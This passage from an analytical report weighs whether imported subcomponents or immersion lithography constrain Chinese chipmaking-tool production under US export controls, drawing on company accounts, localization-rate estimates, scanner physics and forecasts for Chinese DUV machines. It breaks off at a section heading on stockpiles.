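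The controls have weakened this obstacle. They encourage Chinese fabs to develop tools with domestic suppliers, as CSET found in its later report *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*. In Yole Group's *Revolutionizing China’s semiconductor supply chain*, the market researcher Merle Zhao describes many Chinese makers of tools and subsystems that have emerged since 2019 or 2020 and benefit from "extremely rapid feedback" from their customers. China now has several suppliers of liquid and ozone gas generators, after having none until recently. Some toolmakers also own part of their suppliers, which gives them more reason to put up with a long series of tests. Piotech, for example, is both a shareholder and a customer of Hengyunchang, according to Hengyunchang's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026).

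It is therefore fair to say that the hardest parts take years, but the time depends a good deal on how many fabs will take the risk, and on the node. Approval for a 28nm process does not carry over to 7nm, and requirements keep rising. Yole Group lists new problems with contamination, vibration and plasma control below 5nm.

### Can toolmakers switch supplier?

McGuire testified that tools often accept competing parts from several vendors. This weakens the claim that imported parts are the real bottleneck more than anything else in his testimony, because a toolmaker that switches to a Japanese valve still ships the tool, though perhaps later or at a higher cost.

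How much switching vendors helps a toolmaker depends on who else makes the part. Most leading chuck makers are Japanese, so a ban by the United States alone would cut off few of them. RF power is more exposed because the two dominant companies are American. A toolmaker that loses both is left with smaller foreign makers such as Switzerland's COMET, domestic suppliers like Hengyunchang, and its own stockpile. Even if a tool can accept another vendor's part, the toolmaker has to qualify that part before using it. If it has already done so, it can switch by placing an order. Otherwise it has to go through qualification again, though an established vendor will get through it faster than a new one.

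The thesis should therefore be strongest for RF power. But Hengyunchang's orders in hand fell by 22% in the first half of 2025, to 107 million yuan, according to Webull, an online broker. If Chinese toolmakers had been badly short of power supplies, those orders should have risen sharply. Huajin Securities reported that the company expected full-year revenue to drop by about 5–10%, after growth of 66% in 2024.

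The figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of power supplies across Chinese toolmaking, but they don't rule out a shortage. Toolmakers may have stocked up in 2024 or turned to other Chinese suppliers. Hengyunchang's products may also not have been good enough for the advanced tools that most needed them, so there could have been a shortage at 7nm even while sales for older nodes were weak.

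By August 2026, waiting times for imported RF power supplies had reached as much as 24 months, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026). Booming demand for chips had caused worldwide component shortages, and typical waiting times for etching and deposition tools had doubled to 12 months. Yet AMEC was delivering in about nine months and Piotech in about ten, so they evidently had power supplies, whether from storage, earlier orders or Chinese makers. If they were using up stocks, the shortage could still affect them in 2027 or 2028.

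The objection that Chinese toolmakers can buy parts from several vendors holds only while some of those vendors are free to sell. If Japan and the European suppliers' governments matched American controls on parts, a Chinese toolmaker could lose every approved source of a chuck or a power supply at once. Proposals now before Congress are meant to bring this about. The bottleneck thesis is therefore considerably stronger as a forecast of what would happen under fully aligned controls than as a description of 2026, when the allies still sell most parts freely.

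### What localization rates can and cannot show

Both sides of this debate often quote localization rates, but the rates vary widely even for complete tools in the same year. In *China Semicap*, a report for the investment firm Bernstein, Lin and Rasgon (2026) estimate that China supplied 21% of its own wafer fabrication equipment in 2025. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure for semiconductor equipment is 35%, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The Chinese brokerage analysts Zhou and Li (2026) give an estimate close to Bernstein's.

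| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Rasgon | 16% | 21% |
| Zhou and Li | 20% | 22% (forecast) |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% | 35% |

Some of the gap may come from what each source counts. "Semiconductor equipment" can include packaging and testing machines, which Bernstein's category leaves out. The association was also measuring progress against a target of 30%, so it had some reason to prefer a generous definition.

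Localization rates also differ in whether they are measured by number of machines or by value. If a fab buys nine Chinese cleaning tools for $3 million each and one foreign scanner for $60 million, its localization rate is 90% by count and 31% by value. The rate by value also falls in years when fabs stockpile foreign scanners, even if Chinese toolmakers sell more than ever, and it recovers when the stockpiling stops.

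Rates for parts have the same problems, and they also depend on which buyers are counted. According to Zhenbao Technology's filing, toolmakers buy about 53% of non-metal parts, and fabs buy the other 47% directly, largely as replacements. Suppose Chinese makers supply 30% of what toolmakers buy and 10% of what fabs buy directly. Analysts could then correctly report 30% for toolmakers, 10% for fabs, or about 21% for both combined.

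A bigger weakness is that the share of parts bought in China, measured by value, is a poor guide to whether a toolmaker can finish a machine. Tom's Hardware's *China to achieve 'basic' self-sufficiency for chip fab tools this summer* reports that AMEC buys 60% of the parts for its etchers and 80% of those for another line of deposition tools in China, and takes this as a sign that "basic" self-sufficiency is near. But QYResearch values the world market for electrostatic chucks at $1.24 billion in 2024, only about 1% of the $117 billion the industry spent on equipment that year. A toolmaker could buy 99% of its parts by value in China and still be unable to ship any etchers because it can't get the chucks.

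A low localization rate can also mislead, by overstating the risk to a toolmaker. GMT8 Press' *CITIC Securities* (2026) reports the broker's view that localization of key components is still "relatively low", which is probably true. But a toolmaker that imports 40% of its parts is in little danger if each imported part has three willing sellers in different countries, and it may import them only because they are cheaper or better.

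It would be more useful to know how many approved sellers of each part fall outside the controls, how many months of stock the toolmaker holds, and how long qualifying a replacement would take. Toolmakers guard those details closely, which is why the House Select Committee on the CCP wanted the Commerce Department to let them name their critical components confidentially.

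## What happened after Chinese toolmakers were cut off from US parts?

In December 2024 the United States put several of China's largest toolmakers on the Entity List, including NAURA, Piotech, SiCarrier and the Shanghai arm of ACM Research, which makes cleaning tools. American companies then needed a licence to sell them even an ordinary valve. AMEC was apparently not on the list, which makes this a rough natural experiment. If American parts were the binding constraint on the listed toolmakers, their shipments should have stalled or fallen while AMEC's continued as before.

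The effect of the cutoff is hard to isolate. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in late 2024 that American companies could generally sell critical subcomponents to Chinese toolmakers only until October 2022 (CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*). The toolmakers therefore had two years' warning. The controls also pushed Chinese fabs towards Chinese tools, so demand for those tools was rising while the supply of parts was shrinking. Steady sales could hide a parts shortage if the toolmakers would otherwise have grown faster.

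### Sales before and after the listings

In 2025 the Shanghai Stock Exchange questioned Piotech about its finances before a planned share issue. In its reply, Piotech's auditor (2025) compared the company with four rivals.

| Revenue growth on a year earlier | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAURA | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| Piotech | 59% | 52% | 85% |
| ACM Research (Shanghai) | 35% | 44% | 29% |
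| AMEC | 32% | 45% | 46% |
| Hwatsing (polishing tools) | 52% | 36% | 30% |
| All five together | 46% | 39% | 38% |

The combined revenue of NAURA, Piotech and ACM grew by 38% in 2024 and 37% in the first nine months after the listings. AMEC's growth went from 45% to 46%. The growth gap between AMEC and the other three widened by about three percentage points, which is small given how much the individual companies vary.

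Revenue responds slowly, however. Piotech usually delivers a tool 3 to 6 months after the order, and customers then take 3 to 24 months on average to test and accept it, according to Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026). Piotech books the sale only after the customer accepts the tool. Much of its 2025 revenue must have come from tools it built before the listing.

Its accounts allow a rough estimate of actual shipments. A shipped tool stays in Piotech's inventory until the customer accepts it, and its cost then moves to cost of sales. So, measured at cost,

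tools shipped = cost of sales + increase in shipped tools awaiting acceptance

This gives about 170 million yuan a month for 2023, 385 million for 2024 (2.39 billion plus 2.23 billion, over twelve months), and 370 million for the first nine months of 2025 (2.82 billion plus 0.52 billion, over nine months). Shipments more than doubled in the year before the listing and then levelled off, even though revenue was still rising by 85%.

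A shortage of parts could explain this, but so could customers slowing deliveries or a lack of factory space. At the end of 2024, customers had yet to accept tools that had cost Piotech 4.16 billion yuan to build, more than its revenue for the year, so they had good reason to slow new deliveries. Piotech was also planning to spend 1.77 billion yuan on a factory that could build 600 tools a year, which suggests it was worried about factory space.

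Piotech's revenue may also have started to level off in 2026. Its sales rose by 24% in the first nine months but by only 1.8% in the third quarter (Securities Times, 2026). The broker Everbright Securities attributed the slow quarter to an unusually strong one a year earlier and a change in the mix of tools that customers accepted.

### NAURA's shortage in 2026

NAURA's revenue grew by 31% in 2025 (Lü and Wang, analysts at Huatai Securities, 2026) and by 25% in the first half of 2026 (NAURA's *2026年半年度报告摘要*, 2026). Growth slowed to 1.3% in the third quarter. The company said that tight supplies of certain categories of materials had put pressure on the delivery of some orders (National Business Daily's *北方华创：第三季度净利润同比增长5%*, 2026). The word it used for materials, *wuliao*, also covers purchased parts. NAURA did not say which items were in short supply or why.

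By autumn 2026, missing inputs were holding up tools at China's largest toolmaker, as the thesis predicts. But this was almost two years after the listing, during the worldwide shortage of components. Eastmoney's *供应严重短缺！韩国半导体零部件交货周期拉长* (2026) relays a Korean report on two toolmakers facing long waits for parts. One, which makes deposition tools, was waiting ten months for parts that used to take four. The other, which makes laser tools, faced waits of up to 40 months for key parts from Japan, and its supplier could not deliver sooner even for a higher price. Makers of precision parts need two to three years to expand, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

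NAURA would probably have had trouble getting parts in 2026 even without export controls. The controls may still have made the problem worse, because a company with fewer permitted suppliers has fewer alternatives when one of them runs short.

A comparison between companies gives this some support. Hwatsing, whose polishing tools need much less vacuum and plasma hardware, grew quickly in the third quarter, while NAURA and Piotech barely grew. The broker China Securities, quoted by Yicai, named valves, ceramics, RF power supplies and gas boxes as the parts with longer waits for foreign deliveries. Etching and deposition tools use all of these heavily. But two slow companies in one quarter are weak evidence, especially since there is another explanation for one company's slow growth.

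NAURA's inventory doesn't show whether the company is short of parts. It reached 33.9 billion yuan at the end of September 2026, up 18% since January and more than the company's revenue for those nine months (Ifeng's *从高点暴跌超30%、今天涨停，这家芯片龙头发生了什么？*, 2026). A shortage can raise inventory, because a toolmaker missing one part has to hold all the other parts for that tool until it arrives. Inventory also rises when a company prepares for more orders, and customers' advance payments to NAURA were up 23%.

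Prices are some evidence against a severe shortage. NAURA said it had given discounts to customers who bought in bulk, which a company unable to build enough tools would have little reason to do. In 2025 the parts maker Fortune Precision made its first annual loss since going public. In questions to the company, the stock exchange calculated that the average price of its mechanical and electromechanical parts had fallen by 60% and that of its gas delivery systems by 23%. Part of this may reflect a shift towards cheaper products, but toolmakers do not seem to have been bidding up the price of these parts in the year after the listings.

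### What share of the market do Chinese toolmakers have?

Chinese toolmakers' market shares, which cover more companies than the accounts do, also rose after the cut-off. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) uses CSET's Supply Chain Explorer, a database of each country's share of the world market for each type of tool. Chinese companies gained most in ion implanters, where their share rose by 2.8 percentage points in 2025 after falling over the previous five years. Their share in deposition rose by 2.4 points, and both gains were among the five largest by any country in any type of fabrication tool. Etching and cleaning tools also contributed to China's growth, but China lost share in every major category of packaging and testing tools.

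Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market understate how much Chinese fabs rely on them, because they sell mainly at home. China bought about 36.5% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025. If it bought that share of every type of tool, and Chinese companies exported nothing, dividing their world share for each type by 0.365 gives their share of the Chinese market. The results are close to Yole Group's estimates of localization rates for that year.

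| Type of tool | Chinese share of the world market, 2025 | Implied share of the Chinese market | Yole's localization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | 35% | Over 30% |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 28% | Over 30% |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 27% | Over 30% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 0.5% | Low, mainly packaging tools |

Other figures for lithography vary widely. Tom's Hardware gave a domestic share below 5% in one article and about 18% in another. A share of 18% by value would contradict CSET's figure, so the 18% is probably based on the number of machines or includes simpler tools for packaging.

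Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* for the Taiwanese technology news service DIGITIMES, reported that the Chinese share of tools of all types installed at fabs in China had risen from about 25% to about 35% in 2025. The figure must refer to tools installed during the year rather than all the machines in the fabs. Even if half of all new tools were Chinese, fabs would have had to increase their stock of machines by two-thirds in a single year to raise the Chinese share of the total that much. The percentages also match the China Semiconductor Industry Association's figures for both years, so they may well be the same count reported twice.

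Company accounts suggest that 35% is too high as a share of spending. The five toolmakers that Piotech's auditor compared had sales of 47.9 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, or about $9 billion at an annual rate. China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, so the five had about 18% of the market. To reach 35%, SiCarrier and all the smaller companies would have had to sell almost as much as these five. Lin and Rasgon's 21% is more plausible. Huatai Securities also estimated 21% for the second quarter of 2025, with up to 40% in new production lines, according to Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025).

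Estimates of the starting point also differ. CSIS put the domestic share in 2023 at 9.6% based on its own data, and quoted 15% from Bernstein. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) puts it at already 25% in 2021 and 35% in 2025. If both its 2021 figure and the DIGITIMES figure were right, Chinese toolmakers would have gained no share between 2021 and 2024, while the five companies' revenue was growing by around 40% a year. The two figures probably measure different things.

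Despite these differences, each count that covers both 2024 and 2025 shows a rise. Bernstein's estimate rose by one percentage point in 2024 and by five in 2025, so the larger gain came in the year after the listings. Total Chinese spending was about the same in both years, so the share rose because Chinese toolmakers sold more, not just because imports fell.

### What could have hidden a shortage?

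The most obvious possibility is that toolmakers drew on stockpiles. Piotech's stock of raw materials, which includes bought-in parts, rose from 0.82 billion yuan at the end of 2022 to 2.17 billion a year later. Its auditor attributed the increase to the company's growth, slower delivery of some imports, and a deliberate build-up of reserves because of the international situation. In 2025, Piotech returned to routine restocking as it found more suppliers.

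Judging by Piotech's accounts, more than half the cost of the tools it shipped in the first nine months of 2025 must also have come from parts and work it paid for after the listing. Those tools cost about 3.3 billion yuan to make. Piotech held 2.26 billion yuan of materials at the end of 2024 and had used 46% of them by the end of November 2025. The materials it used and the half-built tools it already had came to about 1.5 billion yuan. Its stock of materials also grew by 16% over the nine months, whereas it would have shrunk if the company had been living off its reserves.

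Total stocks can't show whether one irreplaceable American part is running out. Almost two years later, Piotech still had about a third of the materials it held at the end of 2023. These could be a reserve of irreplaceable American parts, or parts for older tools that nobody wants any more. If they are a reserve, the listing hasn't had its full effect yet, and a shortage could still appear in 2027.

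Suppliers in allied countries probably explain more. Many American parts have close equivalents elsewhere, such as vacuum valves from Switzerland's VAT, gas flow controllers from Japan's Horiba and pumps from Japan's Ebara. Piotech had found a wider choice of sellers by 2025, which fits McGuire's testimony that toolmakers turned to allied companies. But Piotech's auditor didn't identify the new sellers, so some may have been Chinese companies, or middlemen selling American goods.

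If parts from allied countries replaced the American ones, American parts were not the binding constraint. But the listings cut off only American parts, so they don't show what would happen if Japan and Europe stopped selling too.

Chinese toolmakers may also have grown only in tools that are easy to make. In 2024 CSIS found that their sales were still almost entirely for older nodes. Tom's Hardware, citing the Chinese research firm Ijiwei, reports that domestic companies supply 50–60% of etching tools at mature nodes, but only 20–30% of thin-film deposition tools. If toolmakers can get parts for 28nm tools but not for 7nm ones, total sales could rise without any progress in advanced production.

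Piotech is a partial counterexample. Its auditor attributed the 85% rise in revenue mainly to tools for advanced processes. But one of the tools named lays down the alternating films used in 3D NAND flash, so "advanced" does not necessarily mean 7nm logic. YMTC, which makes such flash, has reportedly equipped its third fab in Wuhan with more than 50% domestic tools, the share Tom's Hardware says Beijing unofficially requires for new capacity. If etching and deposition parts were the tightest constraint, a flash maker should have found it especially hard to switch to Chinese suppliers, yet YMTC seems to have gone further than most. It also had a head start, because it began replacing American suppliers in 2019, and CSIS notes that more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time.

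Lower reliability is harder to rule out, because toolmakers and fabs rarely publish data on breakdowns and it would not show up in sales figures. If a Chinese etcher with a substitute power supply ruins a few more wafers than a foreign etcher, its maker still records the sale and the fab bears the loss.

There are some indirect signs of such problems. Piotech considers two years the longest a normal acceptance test should take. The cost of its tools that had been with customers for longer than that rose from 102 million yuan at the end of 2022 to 609 million in September 2025, or from 8% to 13% of all its tools awaiting acceptance. In 2026 NAURA partly blamed its lower profit margin on the cost of repeatedly changing parts in new products during customers' tests. Such changes are normal for a new design, but a toolmaker would also have to make them when qualifying substitute parts.

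Some fabs evidently still have doubts about domestic tools. Tom's Hardware reported that the founder of SMIC and the head of AMEC went on state television and urged Chinese fabs to try these tools on their production lines. They would have had little reason to do so if Chinese toolmakers could already sell everything they could build. *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites an official of China's equipment makers' association who said that more than ten or even twenty companies often compete to make the same type of tool, with price wars and scrambles for supplies. The scrambles suggest that some inputs are scarce, but price wars are hard to explain if a lack of parts is limiting tool supply across the industry.

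### What could a line with only Chinese tools make?

The weakest type of tool limits the whole production line. McGuire's 2025 estimate of 90nm for a fab with only Chinese tools is therefore plausible, even though Chinese etchers and deposition tools are already used in advanced fabs.

More recent evidence shows Chinese suppliers making a wider range of tools. In February 2026 China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote that they could provide equipment for almost every stage of advanced chipmaking, but did not specify the node. In November Yicai Global's source counted about ten Chinese developers of lithography machines. Neither report shows that a fab could buy a Chinese scanner for 28nm and run it all day. The 0.2% share reported by CSET suggests that hardly any Chinese lithography tools were on sale in 2025, and Yole Group found that their makers were still concentrating on packaging, which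 needs much coarser patterns.

China is well behind its own schedule for lithography. A government-backed plan from 2015, which CSIS quotes, called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90nm lithography machines before 2020 and for a domestic immersion scanner before 2025. The prototype scanner from SiCarrier's affiliate Yuliangsheng could make McGuire's figure out of date if it proves reliable enough for production. Until then, 90nm remains a reasonable estimate for a line that uses only Chinese tools, although a line that used foreign tools just for lithography and inspection could probably do much better.

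The estimate also suggests that Chinese scanners would limit a production line before RF power supplies did. RF power supplies are one of China's weakest families of parts, but Hengyunchang already has a product for 28nm. If Chinese scanners limit a line to 90nm, better power supplies for its etchers would not let it make finer chips.

A line whose Chinese tools also had to do without foreign parts would be more limited. It might still reach 90nm when it opened, but its chucks, seals and chamber linings would wear out, and each tool would stop when the fab ran out of a spare that no Chinese company could make.

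## Is immersion lithography a tighter constraint than parts for other tools?

Chinese scanners lag far behind Chinese etchers and deposition tools. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an assessment of recent Chinese claims, calls lithography "the most stubborn bottleneck" among tool types. Even in i-line machines, an old type that prints simple chips with 365 nm light, SMEE has only 4% of the world market.

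If imports stopped, a lack of immersion scanners would probably hold China back for years longer than a lack of valves or power supplies. It is less clear that scanners limit China's chip output now, because Chinese fabs have already bought hundreds from ASML.

### How an immersion scanner prints a pattern

The light comes from a laser filled with a gas mixture that includes argon and fluorine. The laser fires thousands of pulses a second at a wavelength of 193 nm. The wavelength has to stay almost perfectly constant, because a lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts and any spread blurs the image. An illuminator evens out the beam and sets the angles at which it strikes the photomask.

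The mask sits on a moving stage. The projection lens below it, a tall column of glass elements, shrinks the image to a quarter of its size. A thin layer of water fills the gap between the last element and the wafer, which moves on its own stage. The scanner lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time, so the two stages sweep in opposite directions, the mask four times as fast as the wafer, until the machine has printed a whole field of up to 26 by 33 mm. Then the wafer steps to the next field.

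Speed makes this much harder. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the throughput of ASML's current immersion scanners at 330 wafers an hour. At roughly 90 fields per wafer, that is about eight fields a second. The stage has to accelerate, sweep and stop at that rate while staying within a few nanometres of its intended path. The water has to follow it without leaving bubbles or droplets that would cause defects.

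The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, is the sine of the widest angle at which light reaches the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever fills the gap. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, such as the resist, the mask and the illumination. Its physical limit is 0.25, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and a good fab can work at about 0.28. With 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35,

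half-pitch = 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

With air instead of water, the same angles would give an aperture of about 0.94 and a half-pitch of 58 nm.

### How the same machine makes 7nm chips

A half-pitch of 40 nm means lines 80 nm apart. That is fine enough for a 28nm chip, whose closest wires are about 90 nm apart. A 7nm chip has wires about 40 nm apart, and its transistors contain silicon fins about 30 nm apart, so the fab has to use multi-patterning.

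The simplest method splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches one set of lines 80 nm apart, measured center to center, then prints a second set in the spaces between them. If the second set is exactly halfway between the first, the lines are 40 nm apart, and each line and gap is 20 nm wide. If the second exposure is off by 5 nm, the gaps are 15 nm and 25 nm. If it is off by 15 nm, one gap shrinks to 5 nm and the wires may short-circuit.

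Another method avoids most of this problem. The fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. The film's thickness sets the spacing, and a deposition tool can control that thickness more precisely than a scanner can position a second exposure. Repeating the process gives four lines for every one printed. The fins need the second doubling because, even at the physical limit of k₁, a single doubling leaves the lines about 36 nm apart. SemiAnalysis reports that both TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and SMIC reached 7nm with quadruple patterning, and that the industry generally considers it the furthest DUV can be extended economically.

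The walls still need cutting to length, which takes further exposures. If walls and gaps are each 15 nm wide, the edge of a cut can stray by at most 7.5 nm before it damages the neighbouring wall or leaves part of the target standing. All the errors in the process combined must stay within that margin. Tom's Hardware gives an overlay error of 2.5 nm for ASML's current immersion scanners, so two masks that are each aligned to the same earlier layer can be 5 nm out of line with each other.

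Chinese toolmakers have published few such figures. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract, worth about 110 million yuan, for a scanner with 110 nm resolution and 15 nm overlay. The scanner uses 248 nm light and is meant for chips much coarser than 7 nm. An overlay of 15 nm may be good enough for those chips but would be useless for 7 nm ones.

Extra exposures also lower yield, as the analyst Samirul Ariff Othman says in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026). Under Kremer's model, the losses can build up quickly. If multi-patterning adds ten critical exposures and 99% of chips survive each one, 90% survive all ten. At a 97% survival rate per exposure, only 74% do.

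### The Chinese machines

SMEE was founded in 2002 with the explicit goal of building DUV machines in China, but it has had little success in chip fabs. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a study based on ASML's history, finds that SMEE has only sold i-line machines in any sustained way, mostly for packaging. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that an executive at a Chinese toolmaker saw an SMEE scanner at a customer's fab and learned that it still did not work properly after a year. In December 2023, a shareholder posted an announcement of SMEE's 28nm immersion scanner, then promptly deleted it. By March 2026, SMEE was saying that customers were in the final stage of validating the scanner.

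Yuliangsheng, the SiCarrier affiliate, was founded only in 2022 but has moved faster. SMIC began testing its scanner in 2025, and the Financial Times compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008.

On July 27, 2026, the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The buyers are SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, another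 large contract chipmaker. Reuters' source expected the machine to need more testing and said it was still far from matching ASML's.

In September the Financial Times gave a higher figure, reporting that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 DUV machines by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). SMIC and Huawei were testing the machine, Huawei on its own production lines, but both were using it for simpler chips than the AI processors it is meant for. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, while All About Industries, a trade publication, cites Chinese media for a plan to deliver six in 2026.

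| Where the figure comes from | Machines | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | 3 | Delivered to fabs for testing by late 2025 |
| The Information, July 2026 | About 5, then 20 | Planned output in 2026 and 2027 |
| DIGITIMES, July 2026 | 5 | Delivered so far |
| Chinese media | 6 | Planned deliveries by the end of 2026 |
| Financial Times, September 2026 | 12 | Planned output by the end of 2026 |

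Aishengna's five machines should not be added to Yuliangsheng's 12, because the two companies appear to be running one programme. They may have planned five machines for the year and then raised the target to 12. Making the other seven between August and December would be a rate of about 17 a year, close to the 20 planned for 2027. Alternatively, the 12 may include the three earlier test machines and some prototypes, since Yuliangsheng is reportedly developing several designs. *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling) reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, so even 12 machines would be only 9% of ASML's total.

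DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE, which still sells machines under its own name, claimed at an exhibition in November that it now bought more than 90% of the key components for its lithography machines in China and was moving into volume production. As with other localization rates, the remainder could include the most important part, in this case the projection lens. SMEE's range also includes older types of scanner, which are easier to build from Chinese parts.

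### The Zeiss lens as a test case

According to the Financial Times, Yuliangsheng's machines use projection lenses made by Zeiss. Zeiss told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, which owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. The newspaper's sources said such lenses might be found on China's second-hand market.

This counts as a subcomponent constraint only if the subcomponent thesis is read broadly; otherwise it is a lithography constraint. The label matters less than what would happen if China could freely buy the lens and nothing else changed.

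China would probably build more scanners. There can't be many second-hand lenses for sale, and taking a lens from a working ASML scanner in China would not increase the number of scanners in the country. Chinese optics companies are trying to close the gap. Huawei's investment arm Habo has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision optics maker spun off from Castech in 2022. Castech produces optical crystals and has named both ASML and Huawei as customers.

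Other parts besides the lens are also in short supply. Two companies dominate the market for DUV light sources: Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser, which Habo also backs, has reportedly supplied lasers for SMEE's older scanners and its new immersion machine, but some of Yuliangsheng's prototypes still use foreign lasers. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays in supplying them capped output in 2026 at around five machines. If that is right, imported parts limit the number of Chinese scanners, and the broad reading of the thesis is correct on this point. The later target of 12 suggests that either the delays eased or the cap was less firm than reported.

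More lenses would do much less to improve the quality of the machines. Yuliangsheng already has Zeiss lenses, if the report is right, but SMIC still relies on ASML's scanners for production. So something other than the lens must be limiting the machine. This evidence is limited because the report covers only some of the prototypes, and a second-hand lens may be worn, come from an old model or lack its first owner's calibration data. TrendForce also noted in 2025 that a new DUV machine typically needs at least a year of repeated adjustment before it is stable enough for production, so part of the delay is normal.

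ASML's history supports this. The NXT:1950i and NXT:1980i use the same wavelength and aperture (1.35), so the formula gives them the same resolution. Yet the AI Futures Project rates the 1950i as good for 22nm with double patterning, and the first version of the 1980i, which came out seven years later, as good for 7nm. ASML had Zeiss as its partner throughout, and it spent much of those seven years making the whole machine faster and more accurate.

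A scanner's stages, sensors and software must work together to place each exposure correctly, and toolmakers learn how to achieve this mainly by running wafers in customers' fabs. JP Morgan analysts wrote in July 2026 that making a handful of immersion scanners is not the same as making ones fit for volume manufacturing, where yield, overlay, throughput and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs" are what count. Aishengna has not published figures for any of these measures.

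A hypothetical example shows how much speed and availability matter. Suppose an ASML scanner prints 330 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time, while a Chinese one prints 150 and is available 60% of the time. They would average 297 and 90 wafers an hour, so replacing one ASML scanner would take more than three Chinese ones. The 12 Chinese scanners planned for 2026 would then do the work of fewer than four from ASML, and any chips lost to poor overlay would reduce their usable output further.

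ASML's immersion scanners cost nearly $90 million each, so on these assumptions the Chinese machine would have to sell for about $27 million to match their capital cost per wafer. TechInsights' *SMEE's 193nm Immersion Tool* likewise estimated that SMEE's scanner would have to sell for a small fraction of ASML's price to compete. But Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre told Sterling that for Chinese customers "it may be this or nothing", and a fab that expects to lose ASML's machines altogether might accept a much worse deal.

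The lens seems to limit how many scanners China can build, and system performance seems to limit what they can be used for. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an interview with Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst, who thinks a prototype achieves nothing alone because thousands of vendors and customers have to coordinate. He describes Huawei as the project manager. Huawei, unlike a lens maker, can press a fab to try an unproven scanner.

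### How long until Chinese scanners are good enough?

Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to produce immersion scanners in high volume between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They cite a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners for 7nm chips later, in the mid-2030s.

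The project calculates its forecast in four ways, each of which takes a Chinese starting date and adds the time that ASML and its industry needed.

| Foreign history | Years taken | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| ASML's first DUV tool (1991) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first DUV tool, 2011 | 2038 |
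| ASML's 2007 scanners to its first 7nm-capable one (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| ASML's 2007 scanners to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The two estimates based on SMEE are weak because the leading Chinese machine comes from a company that started 20 years after SMEE. The two based on the prototype depend on how closely it matches a 2007 scanner, but UBS puts Chinese capabilities at ASML's level of about 2004. All four estimates assume that China will progress no faster than ASML did.

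China's effort could well go faster than ASML's did. ASML had to find out which designs worked, whereas Chinese engineers can take its machines apart, hire its former staff and study decades of published research. They also have far more government money and increasingly capable AI tools, though AI will save less time on physical tests than on software. But ASML had better suppliers and more experienced customers. The AI Futures Project considers these differences but does not settle on how many years they add or subtract.

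Much of the gap between the two forecasts exists because they cover different milestones. UBS forecasts volume production of immersion scanners, which could mean machines for 28nm chips. The AI Futures Project forecasts heavy commercial use at 7nm, which demands much better overlay. A Chinese scanner might do routine 28nm work by about 2030 and 7nm work in the early or middle 2030s. Some insiders are more optimistic. Executives from NAURA and YMTC, writing with Chinese academics, suggested trial operation of a 7nm line with only Chinese equipment as a goal for the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

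### Does the stockpile remove the constraint?

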